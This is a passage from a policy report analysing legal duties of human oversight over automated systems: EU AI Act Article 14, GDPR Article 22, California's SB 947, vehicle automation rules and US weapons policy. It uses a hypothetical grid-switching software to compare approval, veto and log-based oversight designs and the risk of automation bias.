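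Automation bias is also easier to prove when the right decision is known. In the control room, the lowered limit on Line C shows that the proposal was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give a harder example from hiring. A provider says that its software should select every group at no less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. The software then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. An overseer might still consider the result fair, particularly as selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If people disagree about whether the result was unfair, it is hard to prove that the overseer accepted it because of automation bias.

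The clause could also lead to the opposite mistake, with operators refusing sound proposals because a supplier anxious to comply has attached a warning to every one. This would harm the grid company and its customers. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer rules that cover all the relevant biases, and suggest that technical standards refer to the current state of research. Such standards would be more useful than a fixed warning, although researchers don't yet agree on what reduces automation bias most reliably.

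### Two people for one match

Paragraph 5 comes closest to prescribing a design for oversight. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This is an approval gate with two approvers. If each wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). The rule also causes more correct matches to be rejected. If each approver recognises 90 percent of correct matches, together they confirm only 81 percent. In practice their mistakes won't be independent, since both start from the same suggestion by the machine. The word "separately" at least rules out having the second person just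 countersign the first one's answer.

The requirement for two people to verify a match doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though the rest of Article 14 still applies. A false match can be especially harmful in these areas, and police and border forces are likely to be major users of remote biometric identification systems.

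Paragraph 5 applies "in addition" to the measures in paragraph 3, so an approval gate alone isn't enough even where the Act requires one.

### How the loop models disappeared

The expert group described humans in the loop, on the loop and in command in 2019. In a 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission adopted the group's guidelines and gave its own examples of oversight: a person could approve an output before it took effect, review it afterwards, or monitor the system in real time and intervene, or designers could set limits in advance. The first three closely resemble the approval, log and veto versions of the switching software, and the fourth resembles the 90 percent rule.

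The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained neither the three models nor a general requirement for prior approval. The Act keeps parts of the expert group's scheme in different wording. Article 14(4) includes the ability to decide when to use a system, which had been part of "in command", and Article 26 covers the overseer's authority. Griesel and Matschak think lawmakers missed a chance to set specific rules, since the text doesn't even make clear whether oversight must happen in real time.

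Lawmakers seem to have given no official explanation for dropping the models. Griesel and Matschak follow the wording from draft to draft and don't report one. The expert group had doubts about the in-the-loop model, and a Parliament opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier warned that keeping a human in the loop isn't feasible in all cases. Griesel and Matschak consider three categories too few for the variety of AI systems. These would all be sensible reasons for leaving the models out, but there is no evidence that lawmakers acted on them.

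### Human involvement and high-risk status

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a high-risk system must have human oversight to comply with Article 14. The draft doesn't let a provider take its system out of the high-risk class by keeping a person involved. It also treats several AI systems that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting its product into parts that look harmless.

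Laux and Ruschemeier identify a gap that the draft's general rule doesn't close. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including certain systems not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Providers decide whether their own systems qualify. But reviewers with automation bias may just follow the system, and the clause meant to warn them about this bias applies only to high-risk systems. The exemption therefore relies on careful human review but removes a duty that would support it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

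The guidelines were still a draft in the latest available reports. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026), and a final version was expected by the end of the year, according to the newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* of 24 November, did not mention that the guidelines had been adopted, but this is only weak evidence that they had not been. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and these guidelines should matter more for Article 14.

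### When the duty begins

Article 14 was due to apply to systems like the switching software from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, hiring and border control. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the standards are late again. The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 14.

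A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is subject to these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the Commission's draft, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

If the grid company isn't a public authority and installs the switching software in November 2027, it may therefore never have to meet Article 14's oversight requirements. The company would also have a reason not to improve the software, because a significant change in design would bring the whole system under the Act. Connecting the software to the shift log, which would have prevented the mistake about Line C, might count as such a change.

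## Other laws that require a human

Even if Article 14 never applies to the switching software, the grid company may have to involve a person in decisions its other software makes. Suppose the company also buys a program that scores operators on how quickly they deal with proposals. Most operators average 40 seconds per proposal. The operator who keeps opening the shift log averages 75, so the program ranks her last and recommends dismissing her.

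Some laws apply only if no human is meaningfully involved in a decision, while others require a human to make or confirm it. Under vehicle rules, a person's duties depend on what the car is doing. The US military has a general standard of human judgment.

### Laws triggered by a human's absence

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The right covers only decisions that have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way, as a dismissal would. Switching decisions fall outside the article because they are about power lines.

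The right does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Much therefore depends on the word "solely". Article 22 would apply if the program dismissed the operator by itself, but normally not if a manager looked into the matter and made up his own mind. A harder case is a manager who signs whatever the program recommends, which European data protection authorities addressed in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and a token gesture doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all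 the relevant data.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make human oversight possible for every high-risk system. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a company can leave people out of a decision if an exception applies and it provides the required safeguards. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person has a real part in the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed that second route in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay, and a lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused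 consumer loans when the score was too low.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the score. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment matters for the bank clerk in the earlier discussion of loops, who must sign a refusal before it goes out. She is in the loop of the bank's decision, but the credit agency may have made an automated decision before the file reached her. The same could happen to the grid operator if an outside firm supplied the performance scores and managers almost always followed them.

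The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. As in the control room, a high rate of agreement between managers and the score is ambiguous, so an employee who wanted to use the ruling would need other evidence, such as what managers did when the score conflicted with a good personnel record.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU data law, separate from the amendment that postponed Article 14. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026) presents the objections of Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the campaign group EDRi. She fears that companies could call automation "necessary" because they had designed their service around it, even if a person could make the same decision.

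This change may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped it. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's short summary, includes no change to Article 22 among the GDPR changes it describes, but it may have left some out. When the firm published it on 10 November, the Council's text was still only a negotiating position, so the package had not yet amended the article.

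The UK has already rewritten its own rule on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

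The UK Act itself includes the idea of meaningful involvement, whereas in the EU it comes from guidelines. But the Act is also more permissive, generally allowing companies to automate significant decisions if they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more exactly. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes a definition under which the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If the reviewer meets all these conditions, the decision falls outside the rules on automated decision-making, according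 to *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* by Manatt, another law firm.

Suppose the manager who reviews the operator's score has full authority to reject it but doesn't know that the program counts time spent in the shift log as delay. His review is not human involvement under the Californian definition, because he doesn't know how to interpret the output. The result under the UK Act is less certain. His heavy reliance on the score, which is a form of profiling, would count against the company, but the Act doesn't expressly require him to understand how the program works.

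Under all three tests, a company that can show meaningful human involvement avoids obligations to the people affected, so it has a reason to describe its reviewers as more active than they are. The person affected usually sees only the decision and will find it hard to prove that the reviewers did less than the company says.

### Decisions reserved for a human

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery services. At these companies, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, whether the worker is self-employed or an employee. Unlike Article 22, the Directive has no exception for consent, so a company can't ask workers to agree to automated dismissal when they sign up.

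The directive doesn't define what it means for a human to take a decision. Software might prepare the case and recommend closing an account, leaving an employee only to press "confirm". The employee would have taken the decision in the literal sense, but a court could still look at how heavily they relied on the software, as the Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA case, though under a different law.

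Workers also have a right to an explanation of such decisions and can ask the platform to review them. The company may notice a mistake during the review, but a courier may lose income while waiting.

Platforms must also have enough people to oversee how their automated systems affect workers. These overseers need competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions, much like the overseers in Article 26 of the AI Act. Platforms may not dismiss them or treat them badly for doing this job. Articles 14 and 26 have no such protection, although an overseer may be reluctant to use her authority if she could lose her job for it. The grid operator's company could have created this reluctance without intending to, because its ranking measured her speed and not the mistakes she caught.

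The directive takes effect through national laws, so its effect on a particular courier depends on how her country implements it. The deadline for those laws is 2 December 2026.

California's rule on dismissals is more detailed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer's duties depend on how much it relies on an automated decision system:

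- An employer may not rely solely on the system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.
- If it relies on the output to a lesser extent, the duty to corroborate doesn't apply.

If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision. An employer that relied primarily on the system must also tell the employee so in writing. The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and give a human contact.

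Disputes are likely over what counts as primary reliance. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer could say that a score was only one factor among several and skip the corroboration. This is harder in a civil action, because once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This considerably helps the employee's side, since the employer holds most of the evidence.

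TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) calls this a human-in-the-loop law. The statute doesn't use that phrase, but the label fits decisions that rest primarily on software, because the employer can't use the output until a person has corroborated it. The article overstates the requirement when it says that reviewers must provide their own evidence. They may use other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or interviews, but they may also use the same data as the software.

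If the company were in California, this choice could decide the grid operator's case. A manager who opened the response-time records would corroborate her average of 75 seconds without learning why she was slow. If he interviewed her supervisor instead, he might learn that she spends the extra time checking limits in the shift log. The score would then be accurate but arguably misleading, and the company could not use it to dismiss her.

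Checking the output against the software's own data can miss the problem, as with the mistake about Line C. A legal duty to corroborate is therefore much stronger if it requires the reviewer to consult at least one source the system did not use.

The law is also narrower than its nickname suggests. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that lawmakers narrowed the new bill too, removing a right for workers to sue for damages themselves. They also removed "deactivation", the usual term for closing a platform worker's account, from the main prohibition. The term remains in the clause on the burden of proof, where it no longer matches the rest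 of the law.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 40 unlawful dismissals would cost $20,000 if each counted as one violation. A large employer might spend more than that on reviewing the cases properly. Plaintiffs can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees, which may deter employers more than the penalty does. A collective agreement can waive the law altogether if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

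### Duties that change with the car's mode

Vehicle laws need to specify who is responsible for driving at each moment. UN Regulation 157 sets technical rules for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed without further input from the driver. These systems are meant for roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

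The human's role follows the state of the system:

1. The driver switches the system on. It checks that she is in her seat with her belt fastened, and keeps monitoring whether she is available to take over.
2. When the system approaches a situation that it can't handle, such as the end of a suitable road, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to take over. It continues driving while it waits.
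3. If she takes control, the system switches off.
4. If she doesn't respond, it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing down and stopping with the hazard lights on.

The driver can also take over without waiting for a demand. But she doesn't have to watch the road while the system drives, so by this report's definitions she is closer to being out of the loop than on the loop. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself.

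The regulation therefore requires the car to handle cases where the driver fails to respond. It gives less protection against a driver who responds too soon. She may act before she understands the situation, as some drivers did in the take-over experiments, but the car treats her as ready to drive once she takes the wheel.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes journeys with a "user in charge" from journeys without one. A user in charge is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't driving while the automated feature is on. During that time, the user generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The company behind the authorised system is responsible for that instead.

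After a transition demand, the user has a limited period in which to take control. Her immunity ends with that period, and she can then be liable as a driver again. The Act still requires the car to be able to deal safely with the situation if she fails to respond, so her legal duty isn't the only safeguard.

On a journey without a user in charge, everyone inside is a passenger, and a licensed operator has to deal with problems. The operator's staff may be far away and needn't steer the car. One vehicle could have both kinds of feature, for example driving its owner along a motorway while she remains the user in charge, then parking itself after she gets out.

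These vehicle rules show that a law can allow a human not to watch if it makes someone else responsible and requires the machine to handle problems without help. But they work only if engineers can define the handover precisely. That is harder for software that recommends dismissals, because an unfair recommendation doesn't set off an alarm.

### A standard of human judgment

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The department summarises its central requirement as a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

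The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. A sailor defending a ship from incoming missiles might reasonably approve a type of target in advance, while a commander attacking a building in a city might need to examine that particular building. A rule requiring a human to approve every shot would treat both cases the same way.

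This flexibility makes violations hard to identify, though. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. It also notes that the 2023 revision replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was only house style. That may be true, but a lawyer could now argue that the wording is less binding.

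Other parts of the directive are more concrete. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, for instance by showing which actions the system will take and which the operator has to take. It also requires feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An inspector can check these features before anyone uses the weapon, but people can assess whether a commander exercised appropriate judgment in an attack only afterwards, when they already know the outcome.

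The Congressional Research Service lists cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines among the directive's exclusions. The limited scope matters because software can shape a decision to attack without being part of any weapon.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran. Outdated data had reportedly labelled the school a military facility. A commander with full authority and plenty of time could still approve such a strike in good faith if every source she had repeated the old label. Requiring a recent check of the target would then help more than giving her a stronger veto.

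An official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This conflicts with the directive's category of autonomous weapons, unless the official meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon. In that sense, almost any weapon has a human in the loop, even if it then operates alone for a long time.

A newer text may already have replaced the 2023 version of the directive. The president's June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the department 90 days to rewrite the directive and required yearly reviews. The deadline fell in early September. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon had asked to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about a revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought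 Congress should protect the human role in law.

According to the Arms Control Association, a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Commanders and operators would also keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. If the bill passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard by itself. But NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what the judgment would involve.

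### The duties compared

In the table, "implied" means that the arrangement follows from what the rule requires, using this report's definitions of the three models.

| Law or policy | Trigger | What the human must be able to do | Loop model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervene on request where the company relies on contract or consent | None named. A company can stay outside the article with a human in the loop, but only if the involvement is meaningful |
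| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the person affected asks | None named. The human may come in after the decision |
| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | To take a decision outside the rules: interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision | None named. A human in the loop avoids the rules only by meeting these conditions |
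| EU Platform Work Directive | A decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract | Take the decision | None named. In the loop implied |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on a system's output | Corroborate the output or reject it | None named. In the loop implied |
| UN Regulation 157 | A transition demand from the car | Take over the driving | None named. Out of the loop implied until the demand |
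| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with a user in charge | A transition demand from the car | Take control within the set period | None named. Out of the loop implied until the demand |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, without a user in charge | Any journey of this kind | Deal with problems on behalf of the licensed operator | None named. Out of the loop implied for the driving |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Development or use of a weapon that the directive covers | Exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | None named. Any of the three is possible |

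## Whether a loop model can satisfy a duty that does not name it

None of the laws and policies compared above names a loop model. The supplier of the switching software might still advertise the approval version as having a human in the loop and claim that it therefore complies with Article 14. An approval button is cheap to build and easy to show an inspector, so the claim would be convenient. The case against it has six steps:

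1. Under Article 14, providers have to achieve a result, which is that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use.
2. Any design that achieves a required result is good enough, unless the law also prescribes or forbids particular designs.
3. Article 14 doesn't mention loop models, so its silence rules none of them out.
4. A loop model determines only who acts by default and who can intervene.
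5. Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand the system, use its controls and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires that they have competence, training, authority and support.
6. So a system doesn't comply just because it fits a loop model.

### Testing the steps

Article 14 requires a limited result. The provider must make effective oversight possible, but doesn't have to ensure that every overseer catches every mistake. If the operator has a clear display, enough time and a working refuse button, and still approves the disconnection of Line B because she is distracted, the provider hasn't necessarily breached the article. The article also prescribes a method for biometric matches, where it normally requires a two-person check as an approval gate.

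A duty that allows any effective design works only if someone can tell which designs are effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with this kind of requirement. An inspector who can't measure whether operators notice rare mistakes may look for visible features instead, such as an approval button. The loop models could therefore influence how the duty is applied, even though its text doesn't name them.

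Whether step 4 is right that a loop model determines little depends on how the model is defined. Under the attention-based definition from driving research, a person is on the loop only while she is monitoring, so the label already implies some awareness. A company could also count an operator as in the loop only if she is competent, well informed and free to refuse. Having a human in the loop would then be nearly enough for compliance, but only because the company had copied the legal requirements into its definition. It would still have to prove that each requirement was met, and the button would be very weak evidence of that.

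A causal definition also leaves out how the person thinks. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a system from people who think through it, and ask whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement independently. In one of their examples, a clinician oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. She can override its priorities and change its alarm thresholds, but after long use her sense of risk has come to follow its models. A new colleague with the same powers would get the same loop label but might notice a pattern that neither the clinician nor the system detects. Baum and Laux call the clinician's position precarious because an overseer needs some ability to assess the situation independently of the system.

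The supplier could also appeal to the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4, and argue that the power to refuse is the only ability that matters in its system. If a court agreed, an approval gate might be enough. But the supplier would have to explain why someone who can overload a power line with one click doesn't need to understand what she is approving. The supplier also can't control whether Article 26 is met, because the grid company decides who sits at the screen.

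### The three versions and the five abilities

The table shows what each version of the switching software would still lack under paragraph 4, assuming, as before, that the software is high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Act has specified since July 2026 that a component is a safety component if it is meant to stop or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. Software that prevents overloads seems to qualify, while software that only made the grid more efficient would not.

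| Ability | Approval version | Veto version | Log version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system and monitor it | Missing: the age of each limit, and a sign of overloads that the software overlooks | Missing: the same | Missing: the same, and an alert for unusual actions |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Missing: a reason to open the shift log before approving | Missing: a reason to open the log before letting an action pass | Missing: a reason to compare the software's record with the log |
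| (c) Interpret the output | Missing: the limit behind the "95 percent" figure | Missing: the same | Missing: the same, in the record |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can refuse. Missing: enough time, at 400 proposals a shift | She can veto. Missing: enough time, since she has 60 seconds and needs 75 | She can reconnect Line B. Missing: a way to act before harm occurs |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can stop it by approving nothing. Missing: another way to relieve Line A | Missing: one control that stops all pending actions, and another way to relieve Line A | Missing: a stop control, someone on hand to use it, and another way to relieve Line A |

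The first three rows are almost the same for all three versions. Whichever version it had installed, the company could fill most of the gaps in those rows by showing the source and date of every limit and training operators to check them. The choice of loop model mainly affects the last two rows. An approval version that leaves the first three rows empty could easily provide worse oversight than a veto version that fills them.

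### Whether an overseer has to be on the loop

No loop model is sufficient to satisfy a duty of human oversight, but one might still be necessary. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and intervene if necessary, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that oversight implies an on-the-loop role. An overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision, and the process can run without her. Having to click "approve" for each action makes a person part of the process but does not by itself make her an overseer.

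Article 22 of the EU's GDPR seems to call for a human in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as they read it, calls for someone who can actually intervene from outside. They think a well-designed on-the-loop arrangement may therefore protect people better than the in-the-loop arrangement that the GDPR's wording suggests.

One objection is that in many systems the only human is the approver. Suppose the only operator on shift is using the approval version. She opens the log, sees the new limit and refuses to disconnect Line B. She has monitored the system, intervened and prevented harm, so it would be odd to say she wasn't overseeing it.

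The wording of Article 14 supports the objection. Its clause on automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide recommendations for decisions by natural persons, which suggests that lawmakers expected some overseers to make those decisions themselves. Paragraph 5 also treats confirmation by two people as an oversight measure, even though nobody may act on a biometric match without it.

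Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold both roles. The driver of an automated car may be in the loop for choosing the destination, because the car can't set it without her, and on the loop for the driving, because she can take over. By the same reasoning, the operator is in the loop when she approves a proposal and on the loop when she switches the software off after noticing that it has made three bad proposals in an hour.

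The two roles can conflict. The operator has to keep the work moving while asking whether it should continue, and relying on the software to do the work makes it harder to doubt the software when deciding whether to stop. If nobody else can do the job, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent at a higher level review the overall pattern of decisions, or that the system show the operator where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They accept that neither measure removes the conflict.

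The reply makes Baum and Laux's claim easier to defend but less demanding. If an approver can also be an overseer, the claim excludes few systems in which she can refuse proposals and switch the software off. It works better as design advice than as a test of legality, and Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the Act's terms. The advice is still good, because a company shouldn't treat 400 approvals a shift as its oversight, and it should give somebody time away from the queue to ask whether the software still works.

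### Whether an out-of-the-loop design can comply

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". On a strict reading, somebody must be able to step in while the system is acting, which nobody can do in the log version. Paragraph 4 gives this reading some support because it requires that an overseer be able to disregard or override an output "in any particular situation".

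On a more lenient reading, a system is in use for months or years, so a person who regularly reads the record and can switch the software off is overseeing it during that period. Paragraph 4 supports this reading too, since it includes the ability to "reverse" an output, which would matter little if overseers always had to step in before an output took effect.

Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, and that purpose may decide between the interpretations in a particular case. Suppose the damaged section of Line C could carry the extra load for 30 minutes before failing. An operator who read the record every ten minutes could reconnect Line B in time. If she read it once an hour, and the software could act at any moment in that hour, she would be too late about half the time. She is out of the loop in both cases, but only the first arrangement does much to prevent the failure. If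 the first wrong action caused irreversible harm, no reading interval would be short enough.

Proportionality can support either side. The log version is the most autonomous of the three, so the company would presumably have to do more to make up for the missing veto. But if the software had to act within a tenth of a second, a veto would be useless and a court might not insist on one. Corrêa and colleagues give electricity distribution as a case where monitoring is better left to technology than to people, because of the amount of information and the accuracy required. Article 14 still requires oversight by natural persons, so an automatic monitor could support the operator but not replace her.

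The company could also rely on limits set in advance, such as the rule against loading any line above 90 percent. Baum and Laux consider a limit that nobody can change later to be part of the design rather than oversight. Revisable limits amount to oversight only if the people who set them are prepared and able to reduce the risks substantially.

Courts haven't had to rule on this duty, because it doesn't apply until December 2027. It is still unsettled whether later review can be enough by itself, how soon it would have to happen, and what a provider may leave out as disproportionate. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the Act for lacking provisions on the duration of oversight. A company whose system can do irreversible harm would run a considerable legal risk if it relied on later review alone. The risk looks much smaller if staff can reliably undo the system's mistakes before anyone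 is hurt.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A provider that wants more certainty can follow a harmonised standard, if there is one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that recognised European standards organisations write these standards to help providers demonstrate compliance. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI in 2021. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), but they can still try to show that it doesn't. Providers can choose another method, but then they have to justify it themselves.

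The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, which covers quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, so it doesn't help a supplier show compliance with Article 14.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is at an earlier stage. The German standards body DIN published an English draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. As a draft, it gives no presumption of conformity. Some older guidance, including VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), refers to Part 1 of the series because the committee originally planned to cover oversight there.

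The draft's table of contents sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, and doesn't mention any of the loop models. The log version seems to belong under retrospective review and the veto version under continuous monitoring. The approval version doesn't clearly fit any of the three, although a separate clause on remote biometric identification covers technical ways to prevent unreviewed outputs.

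Other headings bear on the unsettled questions. One clause covers the time available to react, and another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The drafters therefore seem to expect some systems to comply even though nobody can stop them in time, but the headings don't show under what conditions. The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, separate from the one on awareness. If the testing clause stays in the final version, providers that follow the standard may have to do more than display the simple warning that Laux and Ruschemeier fear.

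The first edition of the oversight standard may not address every criticism. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) described an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, providers could gain a presumption of conformity from a text that still has known weaknesses.

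### The Spanish guideline

Spain's AI supervision agency does use the loop models in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). The guide says a human should always be in command, with ultimate responsibility for critical decisions. The company using the system then chooses between two levels of autonomy. For high-risk systems, the guide usually recommends a human in the loop who validates every action, even if there are many. It says a human on the loop is "not particularly recommended", because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse.

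AESIA uses "on the loop" to mean that a person reviews actions after the system has carried them out and can reverse them, which most writers on weapons would call out of the loop. The log version is therefore on the loop in AESIA's sense. The veto version fits neither level, because the software acts automatically unless the operator stops it first. The guide doesn't discuss veto windows, though a company that looked only at the labels might conclude that AESIA discourages them.

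The advice to validate every action regardless of volume is also hard to reconcile with the evidence on approval fatigue. In one of AESIA's examples, a doctor approves or adjusts each dose that an insulin system proposes before the patient enters it in the pump. This might work for a few doses a day, but some automated pumps adjust the flow every few minutes, day and night. A doctor who had to approve each change would either delay treatment or start to approve changes without reading them. The guide itself says elsewhere that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

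The guide doesn't treat the loop model as sufficient. Whichever level a company chooses, people must be able to switch the system off immediately, and the system must record what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did. AESIA also recommends training, and a test mode in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to see whether people catch them. The guide links the choice of loop model only to the abilities to override and to stop the system, the two rows of the table where the versions differ most.

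A Spanish company that followed the guide would have a respectable argument that it complied if the agency inspected it, but it would not have a presumption of conformity. AESIA plans to update the guide as the law and the standards change.

### Green's objection and the replies

In a 2022 paper quoted by Wilson and colleagues, Ben Green objected that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. If people can't, he argued, the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms". An agency can adopt a bad system on the grounds that a human will check it, then blame that person when the system goes wrong.

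Suppose the grid company expects two of the 400 proposals in each shift to be wrong, as in the earlier example. It would not buy the software if both took effect. But it assumes the operator will catch 90 percent of the errors, leaving 0.2 per shift, which it accepts. If she actually catches 30 percent, 1.4 errors get through per shift, seven times as many as the company expected. Her checking prevents some errors, but the company bought the software only because it trusted her checking, and without the software none of these errors would have occurred.

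Wilson and colleagues describe a similar incentive in a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the Commission later withdrew. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say their systems had a human in the loop without explaining what the human did.

Article 14 is less open to this abuse because it requires oversight to be effective, which a rubber stamp isn't. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that other countries, including Argentina and South Africa, have less specific requirements for human involvement, and Green's objection applies more strongly to those requirements. But a stricter standard helps only if somebody enforces it, which is difficult while it is hard to measure whether oversight works.

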